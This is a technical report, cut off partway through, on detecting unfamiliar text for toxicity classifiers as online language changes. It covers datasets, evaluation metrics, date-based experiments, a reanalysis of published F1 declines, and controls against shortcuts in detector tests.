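# Out-of-distribution detection for toxicity classifiers as online language changes

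## What toxicity classifiers do and what counts as unfamiliar text

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning abusive, hateful, threatening or otherwise against a stated policy. Newspapers, forums and gaming platforms use these models because their users post far more comments than people can read. Every classifier is trained on comments collected at one time and place, then used on comments from other times and places. Slang changes, new subjects turn up, and some writers disguise their insults to get past the filter.

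Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the attempt to identify comments unlike the classifier's training data. A detector gives each comment a novelty score, which is higher when the text looks less like that data. The site's operator can then withhold the classifier's verdict on high-scoring comments, pass them to a person, or collect them for retraining.

### From labelled comments to a verdict

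Building a toxicity classifier starts with labelled comments. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) asked at least ten crowd workers per comment whether comments from English Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack or harassment. The workers agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The developer therefore has to decide how to label a comment when workers disagree. If seven workers out of ten see an attack, the label can be 1 (the majority view) or 0.7 (the share). Wulczyn and colleagues trained models on both kinds of label, and training on the shares produced the better classifier, even for predicting the majority view.

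Next the text has to become a vector, a list of numbers. The models of 2016 counted short runs of characters, which worked better than counting words, probably because a misspelled swear word still shares most of its letter runs with the correct spelling. Later classifiers mostly start from a pretrained language model such as BERT, which turns a comment into several hundred learned numbers. The last step is much the same in both cases. The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to get a single value z, and squeezes z into a probability:

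p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is the label and p is the model's output. This loss is lowest at p = 1 for a comment labeled 1 and at p = 0.7 for a comment labeled 0.7. A model trained on majority labels therefore estimates the chance that most annotators would object, while a model trained on the share of annotators who objected estimates that share.

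Even before language changes, a toxicity classifier's training data are not a representative sample of the comments it will receive. Wulczyn and colleagues found that only 0.9% of a random sample of Wikipedia comments were attacks, too few to train on, so they added comments that blocked users had written around the time of the block. Attacks then made up 11.7% of the 115,737 labelled comments. As is common practice, they tested their models on a random subset of these comments, so a good result measures performance only on familiar text.

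Finally, whoever uses the classifier chooses a cut-off score above which a comment counts as toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective, the best-known toxicity classifier, and criticises the habit of choosing an ad hoc cut-off such as 0.7. Perspective's developers normalised its scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that seven in ten comments with that score on a real site are toxic. Some sites avoid a hard cut-off. According to a press release from Jigsaw (2021), the Google unit behind Perspective, the New York Times used the scores to order its moderators' queue, while the gaming platform FACEIT used them to issue warnings and bans.

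Four datasets recur in this field. The Jigsaw/Wikipedia data, which grew out of the work just described, contains 223,549 comments from 2004 to 2015, of which 9.6% are toxic, according to Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). Civil Comments holds nearly two million comments from about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues published it in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) and noted which identity groups about 450,000 of the comments mention. ToxiGen (Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2022) consists of about 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, generated by the language model GPT-3. DynaHate (Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) contains about 40,000 texts that trained annotators wrote over four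 rounds, trying each time to fool the current version of a hate-speech classifier.

### What is in use in late 2026

Perspective was the default tool for almost a decade, but its last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw accepted new access requests only until February 2026 and offers no direct help with migration. As of October 2026, existing users can still score comments with it.

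Hartmann and colleagues find no adequate replacement for Perspective. Detoxify is the most used open-source alternative, but its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and it covers seven languages to Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI offers a free endpoint that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm. In its documentation, *Moderation*, OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that policies built on the scores may need recalibration. Hartmann and colleagues report a similar problem with Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored an unchanged, standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

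Some newer tools are large language models that read a written policy along with the comment. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Changing its policy requires new instructions but no retraining. The guide also says that conventional classifiers are faster and cheaper, and that one trained on thousands of examples will probably do better at its particular task. OpenAI runs small classifiers first to decide what the larger model should check. On the support site of the forum software Discourse, users who are losing access to Perspective are advised to switch to a general language model with automation rules.

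A developer building a novelty detector for an open classifier can inspect the model's internal vectors and often its training data. A closed endpoint returns little more than scores, and nobody outside the company knows what its model was trained on. The operator then has to choose a reference set, such as last year's moderated comments, and measure novelty against that. The detector can show that a comment is unlike last year's comments, but the operator can only guess whether it is unlike the endpoint's training data.

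### Toxic, unfamiliar, or misjudged

The usual formal definition comes from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021). A training set consists of pairs of a text x and its label y, drawn from a distribution p(x, y). The task is to decide whether a new text x′ was also drawn from that distribution, which makes it in-distribution, or not, which makes it out-of-distribution. Nobody knows p, and almost any string of words has some small chance of being drawn from it, so in practice a detector computes a score and compares it with a threshold.

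This definition does not depend on whether x′ is toxic or whether the classifier labels it correctly, but people often confuse unfamiliarity, toxicity and classifier error. Suppose a classifier was trained on news-site comments from 2015 to 2017, and "turnip" has since become an insult. The invented comments below cover the possible combinations.

| Comment | Toxic? | Unfamiliar? | Classifier's verdict |
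|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, this explains the council vote well." | No | No | Harmless (right) |
| "Only a fool would write that. Go away." | Yes | No | Toxic (right) |
| "My own parking today was stupid, pathetic and a disgrace." | No | No | Toxic (wrong) |
| "You would lose a debate to a doorstop." | Yes | No | Harmless (wrong) |
| "Fed the starter at 78% hydration, lovely open crumb." | No | Yes | Harmless (right) |
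| "Only a fool bakes at 78% hydration. Go away." | Yes | Yes | Toxic (right) |
| "That boss killed me eleven times. Sick fight, I'm dead." | No | Yes | Toxic (wrong) |
| "Log off, turnip." | Yes | Yes | Harmless (wrong) |

A perfect novelty detector would flag the last four rows. These include the gamer and turnip comments, which the classifier gets wrong, and two comments about bread, which it gets right. The detector would not flag the parking and doorstop comments, which the classifier gets wrong even though the text is ordinary.

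In real data too, how unfamiliar a text looks can be a poor guide to whether a classifier will misjudge it. Arora and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews. It was right on 93.8% of new film reviews and 94.4% of Yelp reviews of businesses. Yet when a detector used a language model to measure how surprising each text was, it rated the Yelp review as more novel than the film review in 98.7% of random pairs. Withholding every verdict on unfamiliar text would have discarded thousands of correct verdicts. In another of their tests, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5% when the sentence pairs came from a different source. The same sort of detector separated those two sources slightly less well, at 94.6% of pairs, even though the change of source did far more harm to accuracy.

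Mistakes on familiar text have a different cause. Kivlichan and colleagues distinguish model uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the training data, from data uncertainty, which comes from raters interpreting the same comment or guidelines differently. More training data reduces only model uncertainty, and novelty scores are meant to detect the gaps that cause it. When annotators agree as weakly as they did on Wikipedia, a fair share of a classifier's errors probably has nothing to do with gaps, and novelty scores won't detect those errors.

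### How text becomes unfamiliar

Researchers describe the change in two vocabularies, which overlap in confusing ways.

Arora and colleagues classify shifts by which features of the text change. They assume that any representation of a text splits into semantic features, which bear on the label, and background features, which do not. Formally, p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b), meaning that the label y gives no information about the background features φ_b. Background shift is a change in those features, such as a new topic, platform or style. Their example is a move from film reviews to book reviews, where "book" replaces "movie" but "best" and "beautifully" keep their meanings. Semantic shift is a change in the features that decide the label, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. Among the comments above, the bread comment is an example of background shift and the turnip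 comment is an example of semantic shift.

Real comments fit this scheme badly because topic and abuse are correlated. Borkan and colleagues note that toxicity models learn to associate the names of frequently attacked groups with toxicity. In Jigsaw's own early tests, which Hartmann and colleagues recount, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Naming a group does not make a comment abusive, so it should count as background, but it appeared alongside abuse in the training data and the classifier came to rely on it. A change in topic alone can therefore change how the classifier scores comments, which is one reason not to conclude from film reviews that background shift is harmless.

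The other vocabulary classifies shifts by which part of p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) changes. Here p(x) is the distribution of incoming texts, and p(y | x) is the probability that a label is right for a given text. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define covariate shift as a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. In this report, concept drift means a change in p(y | x), though some authors use the term for any change over time. Tamang and colleagues call a change in p(y | x) "semantic shift", a term Arora and colleagues use differently, so it helps to check the definition in each paper.

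The word "turnip" can illustrate both kinds of change. "Log off, turnip" hardly ever occurred in 2016 and now occurs daily, so p(x) has changed. "What a turnip!" under a photograph was once praise for a vegetable and is now an insult to the person holding it, so p(y | x) has changed even though the text is the same.

Concept drift of that sort sets a hard limit on every method described below, because a novelty score s(x) depends only on the text x. Suppose a site decides on Monday that telling other users to log off breaks its rules. The comment "Maybe log off for a bit" was acceptable on Sunday and is now a violation, but its text is the same, so its score is too. A larger model or a better threshold can't fix this. The same limit applies to slow changes in what readers find insulting, and to context, since a word that is a slur from a stranger may be a greeting between friends. A model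 that takes a written policy can at least follow a rule change that the operator knows about and writes down. When a norm changes without an announcement, only fresh human labels will show the difference.

A benchmark can change the definition of toxicity along with the texts. An experimenter who trains on Civil Comments and uses DynaHate as the unfamiliar set changes both, because annotators marked toxicity in general in Civil Comments and hate speech in DynaHate. If accuracy drops, part of the drop may come from the new definition, and no detector could have flagged that part.

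Researchers also classify unfamiliar text by its distance from the training data. Near-OOD text comes from the same domain, for example comments on another news site or from a later year. Far-OOD text comes from a different domain, such as legal contracts or computer code. There is no agreed border between the two. Far-OOD text is usually much easier to detect, so good results on contracts are weak evidence that a detector will work on next year's comments. Far-OOD text also matters less here because, as Arora and colleagues point out, people rarely give a system input meant for another task.

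### Scoring a detector

The next table lists the eight comments above and two familiar ones (a suggestion about the ferry timetable and a remark about a quorum rule from 1974), each with an invented novelty score.

| Comment | Novelty score | Really unfamiliar? | Classifier wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread, harmless | 0.95 | Yes | No |
| Boss fight | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| Quorum rule | 0.80 | No | No |
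| Bread, with "fool" | 0.70 | Yes | No |
| Ferry timetable | 0.60 | No | No |
| Parking | 0.50 | No | Yes |
| Doorstop | 0.40 | No | Yes |
| "Fool", ordinary | 0.30 | No | No |
| Turnip | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| Council vote | 0.10 | No | No |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unfamiliar text gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Pairing each of the 4 unfamiliar comments here with each of the 6 familiar ones gives 24 pairs. The harmless bread comment and the boss fight comment each score higher than all six familiar comments, the other bread comment scores higher than five, and the turnip comment scores higher than one. That makes 18 out of 24, or 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Papers on toxicity also use AUROC for the classifier itself, with "toxic" in place of "unfamiliar", so a reader has to check which of the two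 a figure refers to. AUROC can also measure how well the novelty score picks out the classifier's mistakes. In this table, the misjudged comment scores higher than the correctly judged one in only 10 of 24 pairs, or 42%, which is worse than guessing. The numbers are invented, but the definition of AUROC allows such a result.

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of unfamiliar comments that the detector flags. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each unfamiliar comment, going down the list. Here those values are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/9, and their average is about 80%. Guessing would give about 40%, the share of unfamiliar comments in the table. If one counts familiar comments as the positives and reads the list from the bottom, the area is again 80%, but guessing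 would give about 60%, so the detector's improvement over guessing is much smaller.

AUPR also depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar comments. With ten copies of every familiar comment, AUROC stays at 75%, but AUPR for unfamiliar text falls to 58%. On a site where unfamiliar comments are rare, AUPR is closer to what a moderator would notice because it reflects how many of the flagged comments are false alarms.

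FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, measures a detector's errors at a fixed threshold, but it has two opposite definitions. Abbas and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar text, then measure the share of unfamiliar text it wrongly accepts. Arora and colleagues instead set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar text, then measure the share of familiar text it wrongly flags. They call this FAR95, for false alarm rate.

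With so few comments, 95% has to mean all of them. To accept all six familiar comments, the detector must accept every comment scoring up to 0.80, including two of the four unfamiliar ones (the bread with "fool" and the turnip), which gives a rate of 50%. To flag all four unfamiliar comments, it must flag every comment scoring 0.20 or higher, including five of the six familiar ones, which gives a rate of 83%. Papers often call both rates FPR95, and lower is better for both, but 50% in one paper and 83% in another may describe the same detector. In this report, FPR95 means the share of unfamiliar text accepted as familiar, unless otherwise stated.

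## Measuring what language change does to a classifier

Classifiers are usually tested on a random sample of comments from the same months as the training data, which can't show how they will cope with later comments. A developer can measure this by training on earlier comments and testing on later ones. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of another field where data go out of date, notes that random and date-based splits measure different things, and that claims about future performance require a date-based split.

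### Splitting by date, with a control

A classifier may score low on later comments because the language changed or because the comments from those months were harder to judge. The experiment needs a second classifier for comparison to distinguish between these causes.

1. Choose a cut-off date. Comments from before it form the time-based training set, and comments from after it form the test set.
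2. Draw a control training set of the same size at random from the whole period, including the months after the cut-off. Remove those comments from the test set.
3. Train the same kind of model on each training set, using only that set to choose the vocabulary and settings.
4. Test both classifiers on the same later comments, month by month.

A month of text that is hard to classify lowers the performance of both classifiers, so the gap between them estimates how much performance is lost by not training on recent language. The training sets must be the same size because a classifier usually improves with more data. Developers often break the third step by accident, for instance by rescaling the features of the whole dataset before splitting it. This leaks information about the future into training, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* warns that the results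 cannot be repaired afterwards.

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, ran this experiment on 256,173 comments that readers sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators checked every comment before publication and rejected 16,850. The dataset includes these rejected comments, which are missing from data scraped from public pages. Justen and colleagues discarded accepted comments at random until the two classes were equal in size, then trained on roughly the first year and tested on the last eight months. They represented each comment by its use of 3,000 common words and word pairs, and used an automated search to choose among 15 kinds of classifier.

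They measured F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Precision and recall are defined as before, but for toxic comments instead of unfamiliar ones. Researchers compute F1 for the toxic class alone or average the F1 scores of all classes, which they call macro F1.

Over the whole test period, the control reached an F1 of 0.632 and the classifier trained on past data reached 0.590, but the monthly figures are more informative.

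| Test month | Control (random split) | Trained on the past | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.672 | 0.621 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.636 | 0.593 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.617 | 0.532 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.624 | 0.537 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

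The gap stayed at or below about 0.05 until February, then roughly doubled when the pandemic reached Germany. The increase looks more sudden than steady, so these data are better evidence of how one large event affects a classifier than of how fast its performance declines in a year without one.

The older classifier's own decline, from 0.655 to 0.473, is harder to interpret. In June 2020 its precision was 0.604 and its recall 0.605. The F1 of a single class always lies between that class's precision and recall, so 0.473 must be an average over both classes. If accepted and rejected comments had been equally common in June, an average recall of 0.605 would have meant an average F1 of at least about 0.53. The classes were balanced over the whole dataset but evidently not within that month, and imbalance lowers F1 even when language stays the same. The same imbalance affected the control's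 score, so the gap between the two classifiers is a safer measure of the effect of language change.

The control is also an imperfect benchmark. Only 32.7% of its training comments came from the test months, so a fully up-to-date classifier might have done better. But the control tested on March comments had also trained on comments from June, which a real site would not yet have.

Justen and colleagues also split the data into five four-month blocks of 5,007 comments each, trained a classifier on each block and tested it on all the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 when the test block came after the training block, but little or not at all when it came before. They suggest that news vocabulary accumulates, so a classifier trained on comments from 2020 still learns the words used in stories from 2018.

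That asymmetry matters when predicting how much performance a classifier will lose on unfamiliar text. Justen and colleagues measured how similar each pair of blocks was by correlating their ranked word lists, and similarity fell as blocks grew further apart, just as F1 did. But the correlation between two blocks is the same whichever one the classifier trained on, while the performance loss was not. A symmetric measure would therefore give the same warning in both directions, even though the loss was small in one of them.

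Classifiers may also do worse on posts much older than their training data. *ParsHate* (2026), which presents a Persian hate-speech dataset covering 2013 to 2022, tests LLaMA-3, an open language model from Meta, after training on posts from 2020 to early 2023. Macro F1 was above 88 out of 100 for the years 2020 to 2022 but between the mid-50s and mid-60s for 2013 to 2015. Training on all the years gave an overall score of 79.0, compared with 74.8 for the model trained on recent posts.

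### When the mix changes and the language does not

F1 depends on how common toxic comments are, and in several studies this accounts for much of the apparent decay. Let π be the share of comments that are toxic, r the recall, and f the share of harmless comments that the classifier wrongly flags. Then the F1 for the toxic class is

F1 = 2πr / (π + πr + (1 − π)f)

If π falls while r and f stay the same, F1 drops even though the classifier treats each kind of comment as it did before. This happens because there are more harmless comments to produce false alarms and fewer toxic ones to catch.

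In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to label 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, drawn from a dataset of online attacks in Singapore. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 on the hateful class fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. The researchers conclude that the models fail to generalise as hate speech evolves.

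The paper does not give the share of hateful posts in each year, but one can infer it from the scores of FLAN-T5-small, one of the weakest models. FLAN-T5-small never correctly labelled a post hateful and appears to have called every post harmless. If it did, its F1 on the harmless class equals 2q / (1 + q), where q is the share of harmless posts. Its reported values, 0.6708 for 2017 and 0.8278 for 2022, then imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%. One can use those shares and GPT-4o's F1 on each class to calculate GPT-4o's recall and false alarm rate.

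| | Hateful share | Recall | Harmless posts flagged | F1, hateful class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in 2017 | 50% | 0.81 | 31% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o in 2022 | 29% | 0.81 | 36% | 0.60 |
| 2017 behaviour, 2022 mix | 29% | 0.81 | 31% | 0.63 |

GPT-4o caught the same share of hateful posts in both years. The change in the proportion of hateful posts explains about four-fifths of the fall in F1 from 0.76 to 0.60, and a modest rise in false alarms explains the rest. These figures are estimates because Di Bonaventura and colleagues left out answers that ignored the instructions, and 2017 may have few posts, since they dropped earlier years for lack of data. Still, the fall in F1 is poor evidence that GPT-4o had trouble recognising newer hate speech.

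An older Italian experiment, by Florio and colleagues (2020), has the same problem. It was the only other measurement of how abuse classifiers decay that Justen and colleagues knew of when they wrote. Florio and colleagues trained classifiers on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on six monthly samples of about 2,000 tweets, from September 2018 to February 2019. All the tweets concerned immigrants and minorities. F1 on the hateful class fell from 0.557 to 0.330 for AlBERTo, an Italian version of BERT, and from 0.540 to 0.256 for a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier.

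Yet AlBERTo's recall rose from 0.535 to 0.707 between September and February. Its F1 fell only because precision dropped from 0.600 to 0.218, as the share of hateful tweets fell from 32.5% to 8.6%. Had AlBERTo kept its September recall and false-alarm rate, the smaller share of hateful tweets alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.32, slightly below its actual February score. The decline would therefore have happened even if users' vocabulary had stayed the same. It still mattered for moderators, since nearly four in five flags were wrong by February.

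In the same experiment, comparing two versions of AlBERTo on the February tweets gives a better measure of ageing. The version trained on the old data scored 0.330, and a version trained on slightly fewer tweets from the five preceding months scored 0.429. Both were tested on the same tweets, so the difference of about 0.10 can't come from a change in how common hateful tweets were. The two training sets differed in more than age, however, so some of the difference may come from how the researchers collected them.

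A developer can report recall and the false-alarm rate separately for each month, because neither depends directly on π, or draw the same number of toxic and harmless comments from every month before computing F1. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026), a study of dated Reddit posts and Yelp reviews, cuts its data into time windows and reduces each to the size of the smallest, sampling within each class. Stratified sampling normally preserves each window's class mix, so a toxicity experiment would also have to fix the number of comments per class. Small classes also make recall estimates noisy. If 8.6% of 2,000 tweets are hateful, recall is computed from 172 tweets, and a value near 0.7 has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus seven percentage points.

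### Language models and words they may have seen

Pretrained models complicate the split by date because they learn from text during both pretraining and fine-tuning. A developer may fine-tune a model on comments from 2022, but if its pretraining ran to late 2023, it may already have learned the slang of 2023. Most of the models in *Hatevolution* with a known cut-off had learned from text as late as 2022 or 2023, so most of the Reddit posts predate their cut-offs. The experiment compares years with each other and doesn't test how a model performs on language from after its training. That test requires comments written after both stages, and a developer using a closed service may not know when either stage ended.

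To isolate the effect of new words, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on 341 pairs of sentences. The second sentence in each pair replaces one word of the first with a neologism from 2020 to 2023, such as "doomscrolling", but keeps the meaning, so a model should ideally give both the same label. GPT-4o changed its label in 9.4% of pairs and Perspective in 2.9%. Six models changed theirs in more than 10% of pairs. A few never did, mostly because they gave every sentence the same label.

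Replacing a word with a familiar synonym might also change some labels. The experiment does not test this, so it does not show how much of the effect comes from the words being new. OpenAI's older moderation model labelled every sentence harmless and still had a macro F1 of 0.484, which implies that only about 6% of the sentences, or some twenty pairs, were hateful. The test therefore mainly measures whether new words change labels on harmless text, and provides little evidence about how often they hide abuse.

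Di Bonaventura and colleagues also conclude that undated benchmarks are a poor guide to performance over time. They ranked the 20 models on four standard benchmarks and on the Reddit posts, and report rank correlations between −0.15 and −0.28. They made the same comparison for the neologism test. This is weak evidence, because there are only 20 models and all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero.

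The paper's scores do not support the negative sign. Ranking the models by those scores gives positive correlations of 0.66 to 0.75 between the benchmarks and the Reddit posts, and it is unclear how the negative values came about. Models that did well on the undated benchmarks mostly did well on the dated posts, partly because the weakest models did badly on both. The clearest exceptions are classifiers trained on the later rounds of DynaHate. The final version came first on HateCheck, a benchmark of targeted test sentences, with a macro F1 of 0.95, but only ninth on the Reddit posts. A developer choosing between models can use a standard benchmark to rule out the poor ones, but should compare the good ones on recent comments from the site itself.

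None of these results cover the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-4o is more than two years old, and *ParsHate* uses LLaMA-3 and Google's Gemma-3, which are not new either. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) tests a small set of language models on 1,024 English sentences containing queer slang. The models were worse than humans at defining the slang terms, and did worse still without the surrounding sentence. This suggests that community slang remains a weak point, although defining a term is a different task from judging whether a comment is toxic.

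One way to avoid the problem of uncertain training dates is to test with invented words. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to infer the meaning of made-up drug slang from the context of a tweet. Such a word can't have appeared in that sense in any model's training data. The same method would work for insults, provided that the test also includes a version of each comment with an ordinary word in place of the invented one.

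### What changes, and what a novelty score could detect

A developer can't tell from a measured gap whether a novelty detector would help, because only some changes show up in the text.

New words are the clearest sign of language change. In the German data, "corona" never appeared in the training year, then appeared 123 times in January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in March and April. A word-count classifier ignores words outside its vocabulary, so it classifies a comment containing "corona" by the remaining words. A novelty detector that uses the same word counts also ignores "corona". It needs either a feature for unknown words or a model that breaks words into smaller pieces to detect the new word.

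Most new words have nothing to do with abuse. Justen and colleagues list the most frequent new words for each pair of months, and in March and April these include the German for "virologist", "mask requirement" and "panic buying". News events bring in many such words at once, mostly as background shift. A detector will flag calm questions about masks along with comments that blame a minority for the virus, even though the classifier may well be right about the calm questions. The new words from before the pandemic include "nazisau", roughly "Nazi swine", which a moderator would want to know about.

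New meanings are harder to detect because the word is already familiar. In an example from Di Bonaventura and colleagues, "gammon" meant a kind of ham before it became a British political insult. A score based on rare words would miss the new meaning. A score that uses context might flag "gammon" next to a politician's name, but only if that combination is unusual enough.

Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, studied this kind of change over two centuries, using American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. They began with 21,263 entries from existing lists of offensive words and looked for terms that have gained a hateful sense while keeping a harmless one. They filtered the entries using dictionary definitions, word counts and language models, then checked the results by hand, which left 19 terms, including "snowflake", "karen" and "ratchet".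 "Snowflake" occurs 10,836 times in the newspapers and 1,923 times in the online posts. Any large training set will contain the word, mostly in its harmless sense, so its presence alone does not indicate novelty.

HALTT is better suited to testing classifiers than to estimating how often hateful meanings arise. The filtering was unstable. Repeated runs of the same language model shared only about 20% of their selected terms, and single runs of two different models shared about 5%. All 19 terms moved from harmless to hateful. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, because edited newspapers print few slurs and the modern posts include some from extremist forums. They did not test a classifier, but they suggest using the terms to check whether a moderation system wrongly flags comments about the weather or misses newer insults.

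New targets fall somewhere between new words and new meanings. When abusers turn on a different group, they often reuse old insults. The classifier may then recognise the abuse from the insult alone, even if the group's name is unfamiliar. But if it relied on the names of groups it had seen attacked, it may miss the comment. A novelty score can rise because of the new name or the new pairing, but it doesn't show whether the classifier will catch the comment. If people become more hostile to a group that was already a common subject, there may be no unusual wording to detect.

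Reclaimed terms are the worst case for a novelty score. When a group takes over a slur and uses it with pride, the same sentence can be friendly from one writer and abusive from another. The score cannot detect that difference, just as it cannot detect a change in the site's rules. Two sites can therefore measure the same loss of accuracy from a split by date, yet a detector may be much more useful to one than the other. It can help if a new subject caused most of the loss, but it is almost no help if people began to read old words differently.

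### Building a test set for the detector

The experiment so far measures the classifier. Testing a novelty detector requires a familiar set and an unfamiliar set, both excluded from its training data. The familiar set should be held-out comments from the training period. The unfamiliar set can come from three practical sources, which test different abilities.

Testing on later months from the same site comes closest to real use. Suppose a site has comments from January 2023 to September 2026. The developer could train on 2023 and 2024, use the first half of 2025 to compare scores and choose settings, and keep everything after that for a single final test. Without that separation, the developer would be choosing the detector that happens to suit the months used to test it.

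"Later" and "unfamiliar" are not the same thing, however. Most comments in a new month could have appeared two years before. If a share u of later comments is really unfamiliar and the rest look just like old ones, even a perfect detector reaches an AUROC of only

u + (1 − u)/2 = 0.5 + u/2

If a share u of the later comments is unfamiliar, a detector can at best rank all of that share above the old comments, and the rest will rank above them half the time. When u is 20%, the highest possible score is therefore 60%. A score of 58% would be excellent on this test but very poor on a test using legal contracts. To estimate u, a developer can give people a sample of later comments, preferably without dates, and ask them to mark those that contain a new word, meaning, subject or target.

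Holding out one kind of abuse tests for semantic shift more directly. For example, a developer can remove every threat from the training data, train the classifier and the detector on the rest, and then use the threats as unfamiliar text. Some of the work on reconstruction error described later uses this design. Because all the unfamiliar comments are toxic and most familiar ones are harmless, a crude count of swear words might look like a good novelty detector. A fair test compares the held-out threats with familiar toxic comments.

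Testing a detector on comments from another platform combines background shift with many other differences. Users there may write longer or shorter comments, format their text differently and follow different rules. A good result shows that the detector can tell the platforms apart, which is less useful if the classifier works well on both. The labels may also use a different definition of toxicity, so the developer should have the same annotators apply one policy to a sample from each platform.

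For all three sources, the test set should record whether the classifier misjudged each comment. The developer can then compute one AUROC for detecting unfamiliar comments and another for detecting classifier errors. An operator who wants to withhold wrong verdicts will care mostly about the second.

### Controls for shortcuts

A detector can separate two sets of comments for reasons unrelated to language change. For example, the Italian training tweets averaged 24 words and the test tweets 38, because Twitter's older collection tool cut messages at 140 characters and its newer one did not. A detector that flagged long tweets would have appeared to recognise the language of 2018.

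Every evaluation should include a score based only on comment length. If length alone reaches an AUROC of 70% and the proposed detector reaches 72%, there is little evidence that the detector responds to anything else. A length-only AUROC of 30% is just as suspicious, because reversing the score turns it into 70%. The developer can then match the two sets of comments by length and run the comparison again.

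A second control is a bag-of-words classifier, which looks only at which words a comment contains, trained to tell the familiar set from the real unfamiliar set. It is trained on part of each set and tested on a separate part. It shows how easy the sets are to tell apart and which words make it easy, but comparing its score with a real detector's would be unfair, since a real detector has to work without examples of the future. If the classifier separates the sets almost perfectly and its heaviest weights are on "lockdown" and "virologist", the test set reflects a real event. Heavy weights on web-address fragments or a platform's name point to a flaw in the data. If the classifier barely beats guessing, there is little new vocabulary to find, although there may still be new meanings in word combinations, which a bag of words ignores.

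Dates are a common shortcut for detectors when a test set is divided by time. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) controls for a related problem in a test of whether a model's internal activity reveals that a fact has gone out of date. Facts can only go out of date after training ends, so the outdated ones cluster in questions about later years, and a detector might respond to the year in the question. In a comment test, a detector can similarly use "2026" to identify newer comments. It can also use usernames, and Justen and colleagues note that some of the new words on their list may be usernames. A developer can replace years and usernames with neutral placeholders and see how far the AUROC falls. Names of politicians and places need more care, because a newly prominent name may be part of the change that the detector should find.

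It also helps to run the whole procedure on data where the language hasn't changed. The developer splits comments from one period at random, labels one half familiar and the other unfamiliar, and computes the AUROC, which should be close to 50%. *SEROA* (2026), a study of encrypted network traffic, similarly compares how far the features of the training and test data diverge under a split by date and under a random split. Three existing classifiers scored above 90% macro F1 with the random split and about 75% with the split by date. If a detector of unfamiliar comments scores 60% between periods and 59% within one, the scores probably result from a fault in the procedure, such as duplicate comments or a difference in how the code prepared the two halves.

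The last check is whether the detector is picking up toxicity instead of new language. If later months contain more abuse than earlier ones, a score that rises with toxicity will seem to detect new language. It helps to use the toxicity classifier's own output as a baseline and to compute AUROC separately for toxic and harmless comments. A detector that beats chance only when the two groups are pooled is detecting toxicity, which the site's classifier already does.

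## Scoring unfamiliarity from the classifier's own outputs

The novelty scores that take the least compute reuse the numbers a toxicity classifier already calculates when it labels a comment, so they need no extra model. They assume that these numbers point less clearly to one label when a comment is unlike the training data. This assumption often fails for toxic comments, largely because the classifier has only two classes.

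### From logits to novelty scores

Many neural classifiers compute one value per class, called a logit, instead of the single value z described earlier. Let f₁ be the logit for "toxic" and f₂ the logit for "harmless". The softmax function turns them into two probabilities that add up to 1:

p₁ = e^(f₁) / (e^(f₁) + e^(f₂)), and p₂ = 1 − p₁

This is the earlier formula with z = f₁ − f₂, so only the difference between the logits affects the verdict.

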